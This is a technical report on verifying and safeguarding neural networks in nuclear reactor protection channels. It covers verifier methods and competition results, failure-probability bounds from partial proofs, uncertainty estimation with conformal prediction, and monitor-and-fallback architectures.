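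The search can end in three ways. The verifier may show that no counterexample exists, which proves the property for the whole range. It may find a counterexample, which an engineer can confirm by running the network on it. Or it may run out of time, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, call a verifier complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Because time is limited, engineers often have a proof for some parts of the input range and no answer for others. The proven parts form the verified region for that property.

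### Bounding a two-unit network by hand

Most verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, is small enough to do this by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Each unit in the margin network applies ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

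The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound neither proves nor disproves the property. It is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as if each had its own x₂, but the first reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1.

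Branch and bound divides the range and bounds each part separately. Here it is enough to split x₂ at 0.5:

| Part of the range | First term at most | Second term at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The property holds in both halves, so it holds everywhere. The true maximum is 1, which y reaches whenever x₁ is 1. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y is at most 0.9, the verifier could have returned x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

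Proving a tighter bound takes more computation. Splitting x₂ into k equal parts proves that y is at most 1 + 1/k, so a bound of 1.1 takes 10 parts and a bound of 1.01 takes 100. No finite number of parts proves a bound of exactly 1. The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since dividing each of four inputs into 100 parts gives 100 million boxes. Verifiers avoid much of this work by splitting only the boxes whose bounds are still too loose.

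### Linear bounds and constraint solving

A better bound keeps track of the inputs that the terms share. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. The linear bound proves the property without any split.

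The verifier can also split on the state of a unit instead of the value of an input. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Three cases cover everything:

- If the first unit is off, y equals the second term, which is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 and so at most 1.
- If both units are on, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
- If the first is on and the second is off, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.

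Together the cases prove the exact maximum, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. The margin network's 20 hidden units have more than a million on-off combinations, although at most 6,196 can occur with four inputs. Splitting the inputs often takes less computation for a network with few inputs, while splitting the units usually takes less for an image model.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bounds with branching. As Chevalier and colleagues explain, it replaces each ReLU with straight lines, fixes some units as on or off, and then adjusts two sets of numbers to tighten the bound. The first set, α, contains the slopes of the lower lines, and the second, β, contains the weights given to the on-off conditions. The verifier leaves a branch as soon as the bound proves the property there. A graphics processor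 can do these calculations quickly.

Constraint solvers look for a counterexample directly. In the example, the solver would search for values of x₁ and x₂ that satisfy the network's equations and make y greater than 1.5. Each ReLU can be on or off, and the solver discards combinations that lead to a contradiction. According to *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018), early attempts with general-purpose solvers were practical only for very small networks with a single hidden layer. A solver called Reluplex handled larger networks by building ReLUs into the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation. Another approach, mixed-integer programming, represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1.

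### Network sizes and run times

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition that runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN came first. Its developers had added a way to discard parts of the input range where the property was already proved, which cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

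Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a larger contest with 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on six sets of problems, with the average time limit per problem.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
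|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of mechanical parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid dispatch | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
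| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the most similar to the margin network. Each has five inputs, 300 units and about a hundred times as many parameters as the margin network. When researchers first verified them, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems within the limit. α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds for a proof, although one took 12.9 seconds.

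The margin network is therefore small enough for current tools, but its properties could still be hard to prove, because the number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The image classifier has 138 million parameters, but each of its properties covers only changes to a single image. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained undecided. The hardest property to prove for the margin network would probably be one that is only just true over a wide range of inputs, like the bound of 1.01 in the worked example.

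### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is software too and may contain faults. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. An engineer can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice.

Ladner and colleagues include some problems with known answers for this reason. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Most of the other problems have no known answer. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool claimed more than 123. The designers of those problems had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of revealing a false proof.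 ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt its vision-transformer result.

SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound, so an assessor should treat them as test results, not as proof.

For a category A function, a developer could run two verifiers that use different methods and share no code. A better option would be a verifier that writes out its proof for a simpler program to check, as happens with CompCert's proof. The competition's organisers would like to require such proofs eventually.

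Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the plant's processor rounds each result to about seven digits. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, the developer of the margin network could prove that the error stays within 0.099 instead of the allowed 0.1. The remaining 0.001 should be ample to cover rounding in 100 multiplications.

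### Examples from fusion and the power grid

Researchers have applied a verifier to at least one small network for nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields, and its controllers need to know the shape of the field quickly. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 units to predict this field. They then checked one of the networks with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

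They first used Marabou to find the point in the plasma's cross-section where the network predicted a particular field value. The search took 4.9 hours. When they divided the cross-section into eight strips, it took 45 minutes, nearly all of it on the strip that contained the point. This is slow for such a small network, probably because its units use tanh, a smooth curve, rather than ReLU, which is made of two straight pieces. A developer who intends to verify a network should consider this when choosing its units.

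The second check concerned the plasma's magnetic axis, where the predicted field value should be most extreme. Rizqan and colleagues asked whether the network ever predicted an equally extreme value in the zones around the expected position. Marabou found no counterexample for plasma shapes within the training range, and the queries took two minutes in total. For more elongated shapes outside that range, Marabou found counterexamples in every group of queries.

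This result is useful but covers only part of the network's behaviour, because three of its six inputs were fixed. The field values used for comparison came from the network's own predictions, so the proof establishes that the network is consistent with itself but not that the predicted field is correct.

Chevalier and colleagues studied networks that choose the output of each generator on a power grid. Such a network has to respect hundreds or thousands of limits at once, and checking them one at a time is slow. Their solution uses the identity

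min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a and b are the distances from two limits, the smaller of them shows how close the grid is to a violation. Adding layers that compute this minimum to the end of the network reduces all the limits to one number, and the verifier only has to prove that this number never falls below zero. These methods could make verification more than 100 times faster than using a general-purpose optimiser. An engineer could use the same technique to check in one run that the margin estimate is above 0 and below 10.

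### Properties worth proving for an instrument

Four kinds of property are useful for the margin network. The numbers are again invented.

| Property | Example | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | The estimate is between 0 and 10 | Whether any estimate within the bounds is right |
| Monotonic response | More power never raises the estimate | How much the estimate should fall |
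| Stability under sensor noise | Noise changes the estimate by at most 0.02 | Whether the undisturbed estimate was right |
| Agreement with a reference model | The estimate is at most 0.04 above the reference | Whether the reference is right |

A network that always returned 2.0 would have the first three properties, so proving them rules out particular faults but can't support a claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

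To prove monotonic response, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network that receive the same inputs except for a higher power in one. A network with one hidden layer also allows a simpler check. Each hidden unit has one weight on the power input and another on its output. If the product of these two weights is zero or negative for all 20 units, more power can never raise the estimate. An engineer can check this condition by hand, and a developer can impose it during training. Without such a constraint, a network may well not be monotonic. The 2026 competition included 50 problems on monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks, and several tools found counterexamples to all 50.

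Stability proofs often cover much less of the input range than they seem to, because many apply only to a small box around one recorded input. If sensor noise is ±0.5% of each input's range, the box spans 1% of each of the four ranges and fills one hundred-millionth of the total volume. Even a million such proofs would cover at most 1% of that volume. For the margin network, it should be feasible to prove instead that any two inputs no further apart than the noise give nearly the same estimate.

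Agreement with a reference model is the most valuable property to prove because it concerns accuracy, but the reference must be in a form the verifier can process. The aircraft-taxiing problems in the competition suggest a way to do this. Their designers approximated a network with linear formulas, each valid in one part of the input range, and asked whether the network stayed within a stated band around each formula. Nine of the twelve tools entered for these problems decided all 60 of them.

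The margin network's developer could divide a reference model for the critical heat flux into cells in the same way. Suppose a linear formula in each cell stays within 0.01 of the reference, and a verifier proves that the network is at most 0.03 above the formula. The network is then at most 0.04 above the reference. If the reference is itself at most 0.05 too high, the network's estimate is at most 0.09 too high, which meets the requirement that the error be less than 0.1.

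If the reference is a detailed simulation that takes minutes to run, installing it may be impractical because the channel needs a new estimate every 50 milliseconds. But the developer can run such a slow simulation at only a limited number of points, and so has to justify the 0.01 allowance for the conditions between them.

### From a verified region to a failure bound

Suppose the verifier proves this agreement over most of the input range and runs out of time on the rest. A demand counts as inside the verified region if the network's inputs are in that region when the true ratio falls to 1.2. Provided the reference is accurate enough there, the estimate must be below 1.3 at that moment, so the network can't fail. The proof doesn't cover demands outside the region, so a cautious assessor assumes the network always fails on them.

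Let q be the proportion of demands that fall outside the verified region, and r the proportion that fall inside it but at conditions where the reference is more than 0.05 too high. Then

pfd ≤ q + r

If 0.5% of demands fall outside the region and the reference is always accurate enough, the network contributes at most 0.005 to the pfd, which is five times the target of 0.001. The network's actual contribution may be much lower, but the proof alone can't show that.

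The bound also includes the reference model's errors. If the reference is more than 0.05 too high in another 0.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.007. Extending the proof to the whole input range would remove 0.005 of this but leave 0.002, which is still twice the target. Engineers can reduce r only by improving the reference, because neither verification nor a test on simulator data can reveal the reference's errors.

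The developer can estimate q with a simulator by drawing demands from the demand profile and counting how many fall outside the region. This is easier than an ordinary reliability test, because nobody has to judge whether the network's estimate was right. If 50 out of 10,000 independent simulated demands fall outside, the best estimate of q is 0.005, but a careful assessor would use the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 0.0063.

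A partial proof becomes more useful in combination with tests. Let s be the probability that the network fails in a demand outside the verified region. The bound is then

pfd ≤ q × s + r

If q is 0.005 and tests show that s is at most 0.1, the first term is at most 0.0005, which leaves 0.0005 of the 0.001 target for the reference's errors. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing that s is at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 29 independent tests, all drawn from demands outside the region. Without a proof, showing that the system meets the target takes 2,995 tests.

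This large reduction in testing depends on q and r being right. If 2% of demands fall outside the region, the same 29 tests support a failure probability no better than 0.002 per demand. Engineers may also understand the conditions outside the region least, so it may be hard to draw representative tests there. The alternative is to let a conventional trip take over whenever the inputs leave the verified region.

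### Why the share of input volume is the wrong measure

The percentage of the input space that has been verified, such as 99%, is easy to calculate from the sizes of the verified boxes, but it has no fixed relation to the pfd.

Suppose the only unverified part is the corner where pressure and flow are each in the lowest tenth of their range, which, with the ranges specified earlier, means pressure below 129.5 bar and flow below 65% of normal. The corner makes up 1% of the volume. But accidents that reduce the margin tend to involve low pressure or low flow, and 30% of demands might pass through this corner as the ratio falls to 1.2. The bound on the pfd would then be 0.3, even though 99% of the volume is verified. Conversely, a large part of the volume may consist of combinations that never occur in the reactor, and leaving it unverified would not raise the bound.

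The percentage also depends on how the engineer chooses to express the inputs. If a flow can range from 100 to 10,000 units and a proof holds for everything above 1,000, the same proof covers 91% of the range on a linear scale but 50% on a logarithmic one.

A verifier takes longest where a property is only just true, so the boxes it leaves unverified tend to be those where the network's estimate is furthest above the reference. These boxes are likely to be near the edge of the training data, and serious accidents can also move the inputs into this region. The developer should use any remaining computing time first on the unverified boxes that contain the most simulated demands, however small those boxes are.

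## Checking individual predictions during operation

The failure bound from a partial proof depends on how often demands fall outside the verified region. While the plant is running, the channel can check whether the inputs for each estimate are inside that region. If the region is a set of boxes, a short program compares the four inputs with the limits of each box. When the inputs are outside every box, the proof does not cover the estimate, and the channel can switch to something simpler, such as a conventional trip.

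Without a proof, the developer has to judge whether an input resembles the data used for training and testing. Several checks can help, but each misses some errors.

### Ranges and distances

A range check on the margin network rejects any input outside its specified limits. It takes eight comparisons, and engineers can verify it like any other software. However, it accepts unfamiliar combinations of individually ordinary inputs. Nearly a fifth of the rod-bundle conditions in the study by Furlong and colleagues were combinations of this kind.

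A distance check can find these combinations. The program divides the difference in each input by that input's range, so that bars and percentages are comparable, and calculates the distance to the nearest training point:

d = √(Σ((xᵢ − tᵢ)/sᵢ)²)

In this formula, x is the present input, t is the training point and s is the range of each variable. If the nearest training point differs from the present input by 4.5 bar in pressure and 5 percentage points in flow, each difference is a tenth of its range and the distance d is 0.14. The developer could set the limit at the value of d that 99.9% of held-out cases stay below.

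This formula's weakness is that it treats all four inputs as equally important everywhere. The network may be badly wrong at a distance of 0.05 where the critical heat flux changes steeply, yet accurate at 0.3 where the flux hardly changes.

Kernel density estimation measures how densely the training data cover the area around an input. It places a small bump at each training point and adds the bumps together. A low total at the input means it is unlike the training data. If the bumps are too narrow, the check rejects valid inputs between neighbouring training points, and if they are too wide, it accepts inputs far from any data.

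Range, distance and density checks are "model-agnostic", meaning they work without access to the network's weights. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*, a 2024 journal article by Chen, Bao and Dinh, concerns predictions used in nuclear I&C systems. It cites three papers on choosing the width in kernel density estimation, and a simulation benchmark based on two tests at EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in the US. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024) concerns real-time predictions that identify faults in critical infrastructure.

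No check of the inputs can detect a change that leaves them the same, such as a switch to fuel with a different spacer grid. If a pressure transmitter is stuck at its normal reading, a check for unfamiliar inputs will rate that reading as the most familiar.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) also points out that it is often unclear which data an input should resemble. A serious leak is very unusual compared with ten years of plant records, but bundle tests may cover its pressures and flows well. A detector based on plant records would reject the network's estimates in nearly every demand, including those the network handles correctly. The framework therefore counts an input as familiar if the model can be relied on there, which requires that separately trained models give similar predictions and that their uncertainty estimates are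 trustworthy.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can train several networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights, and compare their estimates. The networks should agree where training data are plentiful. Where data are missing, training doesn't force them to agree, so a wide spread is a warning that the estimates may be unreliable.

In a deep ensemble, each network also predicts the noise in the data as a standard deviation. Yaseen and Wu (2022), in *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties*, give a formula for the combined variance, which amounts to

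total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their estimates

Suppose five margin networks return 1.28, 1.30, 1.31, 1.33 and 1.38, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The mean of these estimates is 1.32, and their standard deviation is 0.034. The total standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.034²), or about 0.045. The mean is above the trip limit of 1.3, but by less than half a standard deviation, so it is poor evidence that the reactor can keep running.

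Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Every member of the ensemble learns the same measurement errors, so the spread of their predictions stays small.

A physics model offers a more independent comparison. The channel could run a conventional heat-flux formula beside the network and reject the estimate if the two differ by more than a set amount. This can reveal a network that behaves strangely between training points. But if the formula is often wrong by 10%, a difference of 0.13 near the trip limit is normal, and the developer can't set the threshold low enough to catch an overestimate of 0.1. The comparison also fails if both methods receive the same faulty reading, or if engineers fitted both to the same biased experiments. Calibration monitoring of sensors has an advantage here because it compares the model's estimate with a real measurement, whereas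 no sensor measures the thermal margin.

### How the uncertainty estimates compare

Most of these methods can produce an uncertainty band around each estimate. Wu and colleagues want such a band to contain the stated share of the data, to be no wider than necessary, and to widen outside the training range. They compared several methods on 1,000 artificial data points with known noise, whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at both ends of the input range to 1.0 in the middle. They then applied some of the methods to the SAFARI-1 flux measurements.

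| Method | How it produces a band | Artificial data | Two SAFARI-1 fuel assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Runs one network many times with random units switched off | Nearly constant width | Widest band |
| Bayesian neural network | Draws the weights from probability distributions | Slight adaptation to the noise | Middle |
| Deep ensemble | Combines separately trained networks | Close to the true band | Narrowest band |
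| Gaussian process | Estimates from nearby data, with more doubt further away | Constant width | Not compared |
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | Uses the size of errors on held-out data | Constant width | Not compared |
| Conformal prediction, adaptive width | Scales those errors with a second model | Close to the true band with decision trees, worse with neural networks | Not compared |

The constant bands were too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle, where the noise was greatest. The Gaussian process had this problem partly because the researchers chose to assume constant noise.

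Deep ensembles did well on the artificial data, but their narrow bands on SAFARI-1 are harder to judge because nobody knows the true band there. Wu and colleagues suspect that ensembles may underestimate the uncertainty where the data vary most. Dropout gave the largest uncertainties on SAFARI-1, whereas Bayesian neural networks usually did in Yaseen and Wu's earlier comparison, which used simulations of gas release from fuel and of steam in a rod bundle. A developer therefore can't pick one method as the cautious choice for every problem. The methods also needed different network designs to work well, so some of the differences in their uncertainties may come from the designs.

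Dropout and Bayesian networks use random numbers while running, so the same inputs can give different answers in two tests. This is a practical drawback in a protection channel, but the developer could avoid it by fixing the random choices in advance.

### Conformal prediction

A model's own uncertainty estimate can be wrong. Kim and Yang (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction*, note that a 90% interval calculated from a model's internal variance has no guarantee of containing 90% of true values. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by measuring errors on data the developer kept out of training.

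For the margin network, only overestimates can prevent a trip, so a one-sided band is enough. The developer would follow these steps:

1. Set aside n calibration cases with known true ratios.
2. Run the network on each case and subtract the true ratio from the estimate.
3. Rank the n errors from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the coverage, such as 95%, multiply it by n + 1 and round up to get a whole number k.
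5. Use the k-th error in the ranking as the band.

With 99 calibration cases and 95% coverage, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.06, a new estimate has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 0.06 above the true ratio. The channel could subtract 0.06 from every estimate before comparing it with the trip limit, though the reactor would then trip earlier and have less room to operate.

The method works because a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The 99 known errors leave 100 possible places, and 95 of them are at or below the 95th error. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, though an inaccurate network will have a wide band.

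High coverage requires many cases. For 99.9% coverage, k is 0.999 × (n + 1) rounded up, which exceeds n when n is below 999. With 999 cases, k is 999 and the band equals the largest error seen. With 300 cases, the highest coverage that gives a finite band is about 99.67%.

Even 999 cases give less assurance than the 99.9% figure suggests, because that figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one set may contain unusually small errors. The chance that a band set by the largest of 999 errors covers less than 99.9% of new cases is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 2,995 cases, the same as the number of failure-free tests needed to support a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence. The calculation is the same, with "larger than the band" in place of "failure", so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the amount of testing the developer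 needs.

### When the guarantee doesn't apply

The new case and the calibration cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same demand profile meet this condition, but neighbouring records from one transient don't. *Conformal prediction for uncertainties in nucleon-nucleon scattering* (2025) warns that the coverage guarantee can break down when data are not exchangeable. A band calibrated in normal operation has no guaranteed coverage in an accident.

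Coverage can also fail for a rare accident that is in the profile, because the guarantee, like the pfd, is an average over demands. If large breaks make up less than one demand in a thousand, a 99.9% band can fail to cover any of them and still meet the guarantee.

The developer can calibrate each kind of demand separately, which gives a guarantee for each kind. But a 99.9% band for large breaks then needs 999 large breaks in the calibration data, and the channel has to identify a large break from its sensor readings before it can choose the right band.

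### Results on nuclear data

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to the NRC's critical heat flux database, using 300 calibration cases and a coverage target of 95%. The fixed-width band covered 93.1% of the test data and the adaptive one 96.9%. With 300 calibration cases, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so both results are within ordinary chance variation and neither shows a fault in the method. The adaptive bounds were narrower, averaging 22.8% compared with 31.4% for the fixed-width band.

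Kim and Yang adapted the band differently for the swelling of irradiated metal. They calibrated the error in the logarithm of the swelling rate, so the band is narrow near zero and widens as swelling increases. This suits any quantity whose errors grow roughly in proportion to its size.

Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, tested the method on networks that predict cross sections, which describe how likely neutrons are to react with each kind of nucleus. They simulated 10,000 fuel compositions and kept 1,500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing. When they used one calibration for all outputs, the bands met the 99% target on average but covered too few cases where self-shielding was strong, a problem that an overall coverage figure would have hidden. Self-shielding occurs when a material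 absorbs so many neutrons of a certain energy that few remain for it to react with.

Calibrating separately for different strengths of self-shielding restored the coverage. Nichols and colleagues also trained two small networks to predict the uncertainty of each output and scaled the bands to match. For their least accurate network, this cut the average width of the 99% bands from 0.099 to 0.041.

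A 99% band doesn't limit how far the other 1% of cases can fall outside it. The table gives the worst test error as a multiple of the band's half-width, for groups based on self-shielding and for separate calibration of each of the 2,880 outputs.

| Network's target error | Self-shielding groups, fixed width | Self-shielding groups, adaptive width | Separate outputs, fixed width | Separate outputs, adaptive width |
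|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.25% | 92.6 | 40.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 83.0 | 85.9 | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The multiples are larger for accurate networks partly because their bands are narrower. Still, a multiple of 40 on a 99% band of ±0.01 would mean an error of 0.4 in a thermal margin, which an assessor who saw that band might not expect. For a protection function, the worst errors matter more than the average band width, and the choice of groups affected those errors more than the adaptive scaling did. Nichols and colleagues leave open whether the scaling would still help with data unlike the training data.

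### Testing the calibration

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if its predicted errors match the real ones. Developers can test this at one coverage level by counting how many held-out values fall inside the predicted uncertainty band. They also need to measure the band's width, because they can reach any coverage by making the band wide enough. Cazzola and colleagues compare this trade-off between coverage and width to the one between missed cases and false alarms in a classifier.

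A reliability diagram tests whether the predicted uncertainties are the right size. The developer sorts the cases by predicted uncertainty, divides them into groups and plots the typical actual error in each group against the predicted uncertainty. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration.

A standardised residual is a real error divided by its predicted standard deviation. Over many cases, the residuals should have a standard deviation of 1. A standard deviation of 2 would mean that real errors are typically twice as large as predicted. Nichols and colleagues found standard deviations between 1.02 and 1.08 for cases where the network's own error was larger than the random noise in the simulations. Where the noise was larger, the standard deviation for their most accurate network was 0.43, so the predicted uncertainty was more than twice as large as it should have been. They traced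 this to the simulation program, which overstates the noise because it treats two quantities calculated from the same neutron tracks as independent.

All three tests use averages, which can hide errors that cancel. If the predicted uncertainty is too large in normal operation and too small in leaks, the overall result may look perfect. The developer should therefore repeat the tests for each kind of event. A standard deviation of 1 is also weak evidence of how large the worst 0.1% of errors are, and the protection claim depends on those errors.

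### Missed detections and false alarms

The developer has to choose a threshold to turn any of these measures into a detector. A stricter threshold rejects more bad estimates but also more good ones, so both error rates are needed to judge the detector.

The margin network runs continuously, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If the detector checks one estimate a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it produces about 86 false rejections a day. If each rejection makes the channel signal a trip, the plant can't operate, even with the vote. To meet the limit of one unnecessary trip in ten years, the detector could make only one false rejection in about 315 million checks.

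The channel could wait for several rejections in a row before acting. With a new estimate every 50 milliseconds, five in a row take a quarter of the one second available for the trip. Waiting prevents alarms from brief electrical noise, but not from a valid, unusual operating state that lasts for hours.

A false alarm on an advisory screen does less harm, but operators may stop paying attention to the alarms. Suppose they consult the margin 1,000 times a year and two of the estimates are badly wrong. A detector that catches 95% of bad estimates and rejects 5% of good ones would raise about 50 false alarms and two real ones. Operators who learn that 96% of the alarms are false will probably ignore the real ones too.

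Combining several checks reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Three checks that each reject one valid input in a thousand could together reject three in a thousand.

Missed detections are harder to measure because the developer needs examples of the network being wrong. If the network badly overestimates the margin in 1% of demands, the detector has to catch nine out of ten of these errors to bring the pfd down to 0.001. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the developer needs 29 independent errors, and the detector has to catch all of them. Finding that many errors would take about 2,900 simulated demands, almost as many as a direct test of the 0.001 target requires.

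The developer could find errors faster by, for example, training a second network on data without leaks and checking whether the detector rejects the leaks that this network gets wrong. The result would apply only to that network and to leaks, and the detector might do worse on a kind of accident that nobody thought to leave out. In the nuclear studies, neither Wu and colleagues nor Nichols and colleagues turn their bands into a rule for rejecting estimates. An assessor therefore can't tell from good coverage in their results how often such a rule would miss a dangerous error or stop a healthy plant.

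## Limiting the harm an unverified component can do

Rejecting a doubtful estimate protects the reactor only if another part of the system then decides whether to trip. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that the architecture around an AI component may have to provide the reliability that nobody can demonstrate for the component itself. The safety claim then depends on parts that engineers can verify by conventional methods. According to ONR's 2021 study, this approach is particularly powerful for systems that can move to a safe state when something looks wrong. A protection system can usually do that by tripping the reactor.

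A designer can combine any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Path of the signal | What engineers have to verify | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output limits | Sensors, range check, network, range check, comparator | The limits, the checks and the response to a value outside them | Wrong estimates inside the limits |
| Modules | Sensors, conventional formula, limited correction by the network, comparator | The formula, the limit on the correction and the connections | Errors in the formula |
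| Isolation | Sensors, one-way link, network, screen | The link, and the separation of power supplies and processors | Mistakes by people who act on the screen |
| Monitor with fallback | Sensors, network and formula side by side, switch, comparator | The monitor, the formula and the switch | Errors the monitor misses, and failures of the formula |
| Diverse second channel | Two separate paths from sensors to trip breakers | The second path and its independence | Demands on which both paths fail |

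### Limits and modules

A limit works best when every output it allows is safe. Suppose the margin network helps position the control rods, and a hard-wired limiter blocks any movement that is too fast or goes too far. If the accident analysis shows that the plant can tolerate every sequence of movements within those limits, the network can't cause an accident by moving the rods, whatever its weights, although it can still make the plant run poorly.

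Output limits give much less protection when the output is a trip decision. The comparator outputs either "normal" or "trip", and which one is correct depends on the conditions, so no fixed limit can exclude the wrong one. Checks on the channel are still worth having because they catch crashes and corrupted data. For example, the network should produce a new estimate every 50 milliseconds, and a simple timer can make the channel signal a trip if none arrives for 100 milliseconds.

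Dividing the calculation into modules allows a tighter limit. A conventional formula could calculate the margin and leave the network to supply only a correction, as in the hybrid models that Furlong and colleagues tested on rod bundles. Suppose the formula is never more than 5% too high, and conventional logic stops the correction from raising the result by more than 3%. When the true ratio falls to 1.2, the estimate is at most

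1.2 × 1.05 × 1.03 ≈ 1.298

This is just below the trip limit of 1.3, so the network can't prevent the trip and nobody has to verify its weights for that purpose. It could still cause unnecessary trips by lowering the estimate, so the correction needs a lower limit too.

The safety claim now depends on the formula, so someone has to show that the formula's error stays below 5% for the plant's fuel. The network can then add at most 3% to the estimated margin. This benefit is modest, but it requires no claim about the network's failure probability.

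CNSC, ONR and NRC also favour modules because engineers can trace a fault to a single module and contain it there. They advise engineers to take care when reusing a module for a new task. For example, a camera model that detects fire in an auxiliary building may not have been trained and tested for the conditions in a room with safety equipment.

### Isolation

Because the network only advises operators, engineers can isolate it from the protection system. The protection system sends copies of its measurements through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with only a receiver at the far end, and the network's estimate goes to a screen. Engineers have to verify that nothing can return along the link and that the network shares no power supply, processor or memory with the protection system. They can then show that no failure inside the network can block an automatic trip, including failures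 that nobody has thought of. A wrong estimate can still affect the plant, because operators may raise power if the screen shows too large a margin.

In a protection channel, the network can't be completely isolated because the comparator needs its estimate. Running the network on its own processor still lets the comparator and the timer keep working if the network's program crashes.

### A monitor with a fallback

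Engineers call the usual arrangement of monitor and fallback the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a verified safe controller and a switch between the two controllers. In the margin channel, the network and a conventional formula would both have to run continuously, because the channel has only a second to act. The monitor would check whether the inputs are inside the verified region. The switch would send the network's estimate to the comparator if they are, and the formula's estimate if they are not.

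Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence can't replace the monitor, because it has all the same blind spots as the model. A network trained without examples of a certain kind of leak may report high confidence in a wrong output when one occurs. The monitor therefore needs a criterion that doesn't come from the network.

Adelard's design in ONR's 2021 study, adapted from a standard for uncrewed aircraft, has two monitors. A safety monitor detects when the system is close to an unsafe condition, and a complex-function monitor covers the complex function, here the network. In the margin channel, the complex-function monitor would be the check of the verified region. The safety monitor could be an ordinary comparator that trips the reactor when pressure falls below 130 bar, whatever the network's estimate. Adelard says that designing a monitor requires a hazard analysis of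 both the learned component and the monitored system, and a justification for the signals the monitor uses. A monitor can be as simple as a comparison between two kinds of sensor or as elaborate as a set of equations, but each added equation must also be verified.

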